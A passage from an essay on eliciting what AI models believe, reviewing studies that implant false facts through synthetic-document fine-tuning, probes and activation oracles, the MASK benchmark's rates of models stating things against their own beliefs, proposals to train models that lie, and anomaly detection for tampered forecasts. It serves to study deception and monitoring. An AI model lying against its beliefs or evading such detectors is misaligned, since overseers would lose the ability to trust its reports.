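The demand for accuracy allows for false beliefs because it applies only to certain questions. Herrmann and Levinstein draw an analogy to a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The linguist assumes that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room or whether it is raining, and uses this to work out what the words mean. She doesn't assume that the speaker is right about monetary policy, so once she understands the language, she can discover that the speaker is wrong about it.

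A developer could do the same with a model by first checking a method on simple, settled facts, where the model's beliefs are almost certainly true, and then applying it to questions where the model may be mistaken. She would not count a false answer to those questions against the method. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the work on true beliefs as a starting point for the harder job of detecting systematically false ones.

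They considered a weaker requirement, that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They rejected it because reasonableness is harder to test than truth, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones. But they made an exception for models that learn from specially prepared data, because an experimenter who controls the data could trick a model into terrible beliefs, and reasonableness might then be the better standard. The model with the forged baking documents falls under this exception.

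All three reporters can pass the accuracy check, since people also know the settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly note that "true" coincides on such questions with "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". An earlier study of theirs shows how a probe can track the wrong property. A published probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

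Coherence doesn't separate the reporters either, because both the truth and any consistent set of human opinions are coherent. Requiring that the model use the state a reporter reads separates them better. If developers edit the state that a translator reads, the model's decisions about baking should change, whereas editing something that merely correlates with the truth need not affect them.

### Implanting a false fact

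Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran an experiment close to the before-and-after design. They implanted 24 false facts and measured how deeply the model believed them. In most experiments, they implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some facts concern events after the model's training data ended. Others contradict earlier news, such as a golfer's decision to join a new tour, or specialist knowledge, such as how Roman concrete repairs itself. The most extreme, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge.

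Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the false fact as true, along with a background story that explains it. The target model then trains on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the target model brings up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

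To find out what the model believed without looking at its activations, the researchers gave it tasks that depend on the fact. A model with the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact better than the true one. The fine-tuned models usually acted on the implanted facts, except the most extreme ones.

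Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the real fact as false. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The probe succeeded at a high rate for every kind of fact except the most extreme.

A truth reporter would have rejected every implanted statement. A human simulator would have rejected the claim about cakes but might have accepted the one about Roman concrete, which few people could judge. The probe answered as a direct translator would, even though its training labels recorded the truth and not the model's beliefs. This makes sense because the model is nearly always right about simple general knowledge, so labels of truth in that area also label its beliefs. When truth and belief differed, the probe's answers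 followed belief.

Slocum and colleagues then trained probes differently and got the opposite answers. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, including implanted falsehoods, and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts kept the probe from treating everything implanted as false. These adversarial probes rejected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

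The adversarial probes work like the reporter that learned to associate a dull glint with replicas. They rely on some difference between the implanted falsehoods and other facts, whether or not the model treats that difference as a sign of falsehood. Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes and found that it relied partly on whether a statement seemed normal. Their synthetic documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, which may be what the probe detected. They therefore caution that a model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact just because a probe can pick it out.

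Researchers who scored both kinds of probe against the truth would keep the adversarial probe and discard the one that reported the model's false beliefs.

### Belief or role-play?

The ordinary probe has a weakness too. Slocum and colleagues tried a simpler method of implanting facts, stating them persuasively in the instructions at the start of a conversation. The probe classified these facts as true, but the model often gave them up when someone challenged it. Perhaps the probe detects whatever the model is currently going along with. If so, a fine-tuned model might also be playing the part of someone who bakes cakes at 450°F, while still believing that the right temperature is 350°F.

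Slocum and colleagues told the fine-tuned model that its training had included something false, and asked it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The model used the implanted facts only slightly less after this, while the model that had only read them in its instructions dropped them much more often. The fine-tuned model also kept most of the implanted facts throughout a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions.

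Longer reasoning made little difference. They implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). In one transcript, the model writes that 350°F is the common advice but still settles on the implanted figure, 450°F.

These results make role-play less likely, since a model that was only acting had several chances to stop. But some facts failed the tests. One model applied the inverse cube law to physics problems, yet called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text. It may have been playing a role, or it may believe the law only in some settings. Either way, there is no single belief for a reporter to return, so experimenters should exclude such facts from tests of reporters. They should do this before running the reporter, because excluding facts afterwards would let them keep only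 the cases where it did well.

The objection applies more strongly to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to treat anything inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. The training documents covered many false facts, and each document followed a tag containing its fact. The tests used facts the model had never seen. An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9% of answers met this standard before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

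A fact stated in the prompt looks a lot like an instruction to pretend, so Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief inside the model. The lens estimates how a middle layer's activations would affect the final output and expresses the estimate as words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up.

In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the tag contained a falsehood than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more often with a falsehood in the tag than with a true fact. The experiments also included 25 models that had each learned a single false fact from documents in the ordinary way. Those models showed little sign of disbelieving the fact they had learned, but still registered other falsehoods as false.

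A truth reporter would have flagged the same falsehood in every model, and so would a human simulator if the falsehood was one that people recognize. The lens gave different readings for different models even though the facts were the same, as a direct translator should.

This is evidence against role-play, but it isn't conclusive. The special training also reduced the signs of disbelief for false statements outside the tag, so part of the effect may be that such words come up less in general. The model gave in to a user's objections more easily than the models that had learned one fact each. A further round of training rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that this could teach it to hide the source without changing what it believes. They don't claim to have implanted beliefs about the model's own situation, because they measured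 only behavior there, which can't distinguish believing a statement from going along with it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem. Researchers check whether fine-tuning has implanted a belief with much the same techniques they use to check for any other belief. We know from the forged documents what the model had reason to believe, but our evidence that it formed the belief still comes from its behavior and activations. We can use that evidence to test a new reporter only if the reporter doesn't rely on the same signs.

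The same work suggests training models to believe something false and lie about it. For example, a model might believe that cakes bake at 450°F but have learned to tell people 350°F. A direct translator should return 450, while a truth reporter, a person who knows about baking and the model itself would all say 350. Role-play is also a poorer explanation here, because a model playing someone who believes 450 would have no obvious reason to say 350.

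The objection would lose its force if a role shaped every plan and forecast and continued in every setting. Theories that tie content to use would then give us little reason to call the role anything but belief.

### False beliefs that nobody implanted

Experimenters can avoid the problem by using mistakes that a model already makes. Slocum and colleagues came across some when they paired surprising news from after the training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, with false versions in which the events never happened. The unmodified model already leaned towards the false versions when it answered. A reporter that returned "Assad is still in power" for such a model would be reporting a natural mistake, and a truth reporter and a well-informed person would both disagree with it. The belief may be weak, though, since the unmodified model declined to answer about half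 of the direct questions on these events, often because they fell after its cutoff.

*The MASK Benchmark* has a larger set of natural beliefs, with 1,500 examples. It establishes a belief by asking the model about a fact three times without pressure to lie, and it adds two indirect questions for yes/no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, it records that the model has no belief. It leaves out obvious role-play, such as requests to say that the moon is made of cheese. It also leaves out prompts that claim new evidence, because they might change what the model believes.

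In tests of 30 models in early 2025, the share of examples on which a model contradicted its own belief ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2 among the ten models listed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

MASK would distinguish between the reporters if they answered in the model's place. Suppose a model has true beliefs on 1,100 of the examples, false beliefs on 250, and no belief on 150. A direct translator would never contradict the model's beliefs, while a truth reporter would contradict the 250 false ones, and MASK's definition would count each of those true statements as a lie. A human simulator would count as lying wherever people's opinions differ from the model's.

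The score depends on how accurately the benchmark identifies the model's beliefs. A model that consistently hid a belief, even from neutral questions, would be scored as honest. One of the six kinds of prompt has no questions about belief. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, so the benchmark treats those facts as the model's beliefs.

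*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* depends less on any single answer. Its experiments use 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, nine models gave 16 responses, which included probabilities, bets and decisions. A statistical procedure then looks for one number, z, between 0 and 1, that accounts for all of them. For a yes/no decision j, the assumed relation is

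logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z), and αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model makes that kind of decision. If α is 1.1 and β is 1, the model is as likely as not to order a test when z is about 0.25. When z is 0.6, it orders the test about 82% of the time.

For the strongest models, z predicted responses that the procedure hadn't used. Given two cases with different responses, it ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also changed their decisions when the same choice appeared as a bet, while the strongest models mostly didn't.

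z is calculated without using the true outcome, so it is a suitable answer key for testing reporters. If a patient is healthy but z is 0.8 and a doctor would put the chance of disease at 0.3, a direct translator should return about 0.8, a truth reporter should return "no disease", and a human simulator should return 0.3. The study looks only at behavior and doesn't test any method of reading activations.

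It does show why such tests have to read the activations and measure the belief after the same line of reasoning. For two models, the experimenters sampled five lines of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written. A reporter that reads activations after one line of reasoning could therefore be right and still disagree with a belief measured after another.

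An answer key of this kind would be useful for methods such as those in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. In one test, models learned details about 100 invented people from 500 synthetic texts about each. The oracle then had to report details such as a person's favorite food from the activations that the person's name alone produced. Nobody could guess the answers from knowledge of the world, so this test is hard for a human simulator. But the test includes no false beliefs in the relevant sense, because there are no facts about these people for the model to get wrong.

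The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The fine-tuned models themselves may not have learned the facts robustly, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained their oracles on questions such as "Is this statement true?" This does no harm on simple facts, as the ordinary truth probe showed. But if the training statements include misconceptions that the target model believes, correct labels teach the oracle to contradict the model. Running an oracle on a model with an implanted falsehood would show whether the oracle had learned to report the model's beliefs or the truth.

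The experiments with language models also largely avoid the disjunction problem, because their questions and answers consist of words with public meanings. A model that writes 450 into an oven's code is unlikely to believe "350 or 450". Reproducing the fooled case would require a model that forecasts video, replicas that were absent from its training data, and separate evidence of what the model believes the stone is, such as the scale reading it forecasts when someone weighs the stone.

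## Can elicitation work without a settled theory of content?

Theories of content differ on whether the fooled predictor is mistaken, and philosophers show no sign of settling on one theory. Christiano and colleagues think work on ELK can go ahead anyway. They don't expect a formal definition of knowledge until ELK is solved. Until then, people have to judge case by case whether the model knew better.

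### Starting with clear failures

Every method Christiano and colleagues know of fails in cases where nobody doubts what the model knows. If the predictor is working out how the thief will doctor the camera, and the reporter says that nobody touched it, we don't need a theory of content to see that the reporter has failed. They would count it as significant progress if the best methods failed only in debatable cases.

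This works because the breaker needs only one clear case to reject a method, and can choose which case to use. A theory of content often wouldn't change the verdict. In the tampering case, for instance, the diamond node is off, so the human simulator's "yes" is wrong whether the node means "diamond" or "diamond or replica".

Christiano and colleagues also think it is hard to say what we want from a solution before we face a concrete situation that calls for one. But they are only postponing the philosophy. If a method handled all the clear cases, they would next look for cases where it isn't clear what the reporter should do. They even suggest that a better account of how the predictor's model corresponds to reality might lead to a solution.

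Clear cases are better for showing that a method fails than that it works. A method could pass all of them and still mishandle mistaken beliefs, if those beliefs are among the unclear cases.

### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid unclear cases by restricting the questions. In "narrow" elicitation, people ask only about things they already understand, where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

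In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. The reporter can reasonably attribute this to chance, since people have no detailed account of why Bob would say "7". But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". It would be plainly wrong to report that he said it because he learned it at school.

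When a question is borderline, asking about an object's history can help. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. But we can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe, people can work out the harder questions later. It should be obvious whether people are alive and healthy as long as things go well, so if that becomes a borderline question, something has already gone wrong.

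### Is the fooled case as clear as the tampering case?

"Is the diamond in the vault?" is a narrow question even in the fooled case, because anyone who knew about the swap would say "no". But we can understand the question and still be unsure what the predictor believes. It may mistakenly believe that a diamond is on the pedestal, or it may correctly believe only that something on the pedestal looks like a diamond.

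The best argument that the case is clear is that people recognize mistakes, just as they recognize knowledge, without a theory of content. If a guest bites into a wax apple, we say she took it for an apple. If she had believed only that it looked like an apple, which is true, she wouldn't have bitten it. Similarly, if a predictor confidently forecasts a diamond's weight for a zirconia copy, we can tell that it has mistaken the copy for a diamond.

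The breaker can also choose a predictor whose mistakes are beyond dispute. In the Game of Life example, the predictor gave a probability of 0.9 to a glider that wasn't there, so its best guess was definitely wrong. If a training method produced a reporter that didn't report the glider, the method would clearly have failed.

The best reply is that this example is clear because Christiano and colleagues stipulated what the predictor's state represents. Likewise, anyone who labels a node in a Bayes net "diamond in vault" has already chosen between the two readings. A trained network has no such labels, and when we say it "thinks there's a diamond", we may just be using the concept that comes naturally to us.

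As with Dennett's soft-drink machine, people with different purposes could agree on every fact about how the predictor works and still disagree about whether it made a mistake.

In the tampering case, a judge can point to details of the forecast that the predictor could hardly have got right without registering the tampering. The judge may have no such evidence in the fooled case, because both readings may fit every forecast the predictor has made.

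How clearly a fooled predictor holds a false belief therefore depends on what it forecasts. If it makes definite forecasts about weighing and scratching the stone, most people would agree about what it believes. If it has only ever forecast pictures of stones at rest, calling it mistaken requires choosing one interpretation of what it believes.

Christiano and colleagues can set aside predictors that don't know better, because their success condition accepts either answer in those cases. They treat a predictor's ignorance as a limit on its abilities and accept, for example, that an AI "completely oblivious to the possibility of an adversary" can't defend us against one. But someone who wants a reporter to reveal the predictor's mistakes can't set these cases aside.

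Asking about an object's history sometimes avoids the choice between the two readings. The owner could ask, "Is this the same stone that was here on Monday?" If the predictor represents one object staying in place since Monday, it is wrong on both readings, because the diamond-looking thing there now isn't the one that was there then. A critic could still say that the predictor's state means "the same stone or a seamless substitute". And a predictor that doesn't keep track of objects may not represent whether the stone is the same.

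### Listening to the reporter that raises the alarm

In an emergency, Christiano and colleagues would reject a plan if any one of their reporters reported tampering. They would make the reporters differ by varying the training data, penalties and architectures. They think a reporter that does well in training but fails on new scenes is probably doing something like human simulation. So they would heed one reporter's alarm if a person wouldn't have raised it, even if all the other reporters disagreed. They add that this reasoning fails if training rewards the reporters for sounding alarms or for being different from one another.

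The owner can reject a plan if any reporter reports tampering, without knowing which reporter is the direct translator or what the predictor's states mean. Suppose there are ten reporters, each with an independent 20% chance of being a direct translator. The chance that at least one is, and so reports the tampering, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But using more reporters also produces more false alarms. If each reporter independently raises one for 2% of good plans, the owner will reject about 18% of good plans.

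When the predictor is fooled, adding reporters hardly helps, because they all depend on what the same predictor has worked out. The direct translators answer "yes" because the predictor believes the diamond is there, and the human simulators answer "yes" because a person would. A reporter trained on true labels might still answer "no" because of a dull glint, but it wouldn't be reporting the predictor's belief.

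The policy also hides false alarms. If the predictor wrongly infers a theft, a direct translator reports a theft and the owner rejects a good plan. She may never learn that the predictor was wrong.

In its discussion of the prize entries, the Alignment Research Center considers the opposite policy of selecting reporters that agree with one another. It objects that this can help only if some of them are already direct translators, and that getting even one direct translator would achieve most of an ensemble's purpose. In the fooled case, the reporters that agree would all be wrong.

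### Looking for unusual causes

Another approach checks whether a forecast came about in the usual way, without asking what the predictor believes. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers collect scenes in which the diamond looks safe and is safe. They then try to explain, in terms of the network's weights and typical inputs, why it forecasts such consistent pictures of a diamond. When the network forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies.

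For example, the usual explanation might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If the predictor works out that a thief will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames, it forecasts the same picture, but now because the thief chose a lookalike. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as abnormal, because the arrangement normally stays the same through small disturbances, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to restore it.

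In practice there will be several usual explanations, and developers won't know which of them are harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that the diamond looks safe in the training scenes for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 0.950 |
| Someone tries and the vault stops him | 0.045 |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.005 |

The developers don't have this table, but they are confident that bad reasons account for at most 1% of the scenes. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% might therefore be the complete set of good ones. Two sets qualify, one with all three reasons and one with only the two that don't involve tampering. The developers judge each new forecast by the qualifying set that explains it worst. If the forecast depends on tampering, the set without tampering doesn't explain it at all, so they reject the plan.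 If the vault stops a thief, both sets explain the forecast, so they accept the plan.

Suppose training included hardly any robberies, so that the shares were 0.991, 0.004 and 0.005. "Nobody tries to steal the diamond" would then qualify by itself, and the developers would reject a plan that successfully stopped a thief. The Alignment Research Center considers such false alarms a severe problem.

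It suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody attacks or the vault stops an attack, the diamond's safety is the common cause of normal readings from the camera and the plate. A thief who tampers has to interfere with each sensor separately. The developers would therefore accept an unfamiliar plan if its effects on both sensors passed through that common cause.

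This solution doesn't require the developers to say what any node means, but it does depend on whether the predictor distinguishes diamonds from replicas. Suppose the predictor has a single node for "diamond-looking object of the right weight on the plate", which a plan can switch on by protecting the diamond or installing a good replica. The replica then affects both sensors through the usual common cause, just as a successful defense does, and the replica plan would probably pass. If the predictor had separate nodes for diamonds and replicas, the developers would have a way to catch that plan.

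In the fooled case, the predictor does not predict the swap. It forecasts a picture of a diamond by the same computation as in an ordinary scene, so the method should report nothing unusual. That report is correct, because the abnormal event happened in the vault and not in the predictor. The report is the same whether the predictor believes "diamond" or "diamond-looking thing", so the method avoids having to choose between the two readings. But it also fails to reveal the mistake, and an owner who took "nothing unusual" to mean "the diamond is safe" would be misled.

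The technique could still help with other questions about error. In one of the center's suggested tests, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, either because the language model doesn't know the answer or because it thinks the character doesn't. In another, a model says that at least one of two statements is true, and the aim is to find out which one it had in mind. The technique might also separate diamonds from replicas if they switched on a node through different computations, but a perfect replica goes through the same computation as a diamond.

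The approach also needs a precise notion of explanation, which the center admitted it didn't have. So it replaces one undefined term, "knowledge", with another, although "explanation" may be easier to define mathematically.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center said it had shifted almost entirely to studying such explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an "optional" ingredient of the center's plan. It also lists a mathematically defined standard for scoring states of the world or a model's outputs, without calling it optional.

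*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors on quirky models, which answer differently in Alice's context than in Bob's. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none did on every task. Even a perfect detector of Bob's manner of answering wouldn't find the model's own errors, because a model that sincerely gets a question wrong in Alice's context is answering in its usual way.

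### Identifying the beliefs after all

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we need to know what AI systems believe and want. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude, since it matters whether a system believes a war has started or wants one to start.

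His main challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to build a system that lists another system's beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. A log for the vault's predictor might contain "Judgment, credence 0.97: the diamond is in the vault" or, if the other reading is correct, "Judgment, credence 0.97: a diamond-looking thing is on the pedestal". Whoever builds the logger has to decide which entry it should write.

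Identifying a network's beliefs would be straightforward with a complete theory of content and full knowledge of the network and its surroundings. Chalmers says that we have nothing close to a complete theory, and that it isn't obvious that one is possible. But he expects partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, and thinks that work on AI may help develop them. So he wants to identify beliefs but doesn't think researchers must choose a theory before they start.

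He shows, however, that their methods already rely on ideas about content. A probe relies on information, because it detects activity that correlates with some state of the world. Experiments that change a network's activity and measure the effects rely on use. In one study he describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found activity that indicated a black tile on a certain square. When they altered the activity to indicate a white tile, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile, so information and use supported the same interpretation.

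Many philosophers now combine information-based and use-based theories, since information seems to work better for perception and use for abstract concepts. Chalmers also holds that any adequate theory should allow for misrepresentation. That rules out the crudest causal theories, but the fooled predictor is still correct under some theories that meet this condition.

When the predictor is fooled, information and use can support different answers about what its state represents. The state correlates more reliably with diamond-looking things than with diamonds, but the predictor's weight forecasts may fit only diamonds. Chalmers has proposed a theory in which something like information is central to perception and use is central to thought. To apply it to the predictor, we would have to decide whether recognizing a stone in footage and forecasting its weight counts as perception or thought.

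Chalmers also discusses "narrow content", which depends only on a system's internal state and is unrelated to narrow elicitation. On most theories, content depends partly on the environment, so "water" means something different on a planet with another watery liquid. He thinks that for many purposes we could instead use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". This would suit a reporter, which reads only the predictor's state. Two predictors with identical weights but different training histories would get the same description.

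But we would still have to choose the description. If the replica is zirconia, it fits "the sparkling stone on the pedestal" but not "the sparkling stone that weighs 2.0 grams", so the predictor is right under the first description and wrong under the second.

One of Chalmers's remarks about logging narrows the disagreement. A system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless "or" statements that follow from it, so a log has to leave most of them out. A predictor that believes a diamond is there arguably also believes that a diamond or a replica is there. If the object is a replica, the first belief is false and the second is true. So the predictor may be mistaken even if "diamond or replica" fits its state, and a developer also has to find out whether it believes the object is a diamond.

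Chalmers suggests that if a system keeps giving the same wrong answer, it probably has a false belief, whereas answers that vary with the prompt suggest that it has no stable belief. This test works best for systems that answer in words people already understand. The vault's predictor may produce the same 0.97 every time a replica appears, but we can't tell from that consistency whether the 0.97 is about diamonds or about things that look like them.
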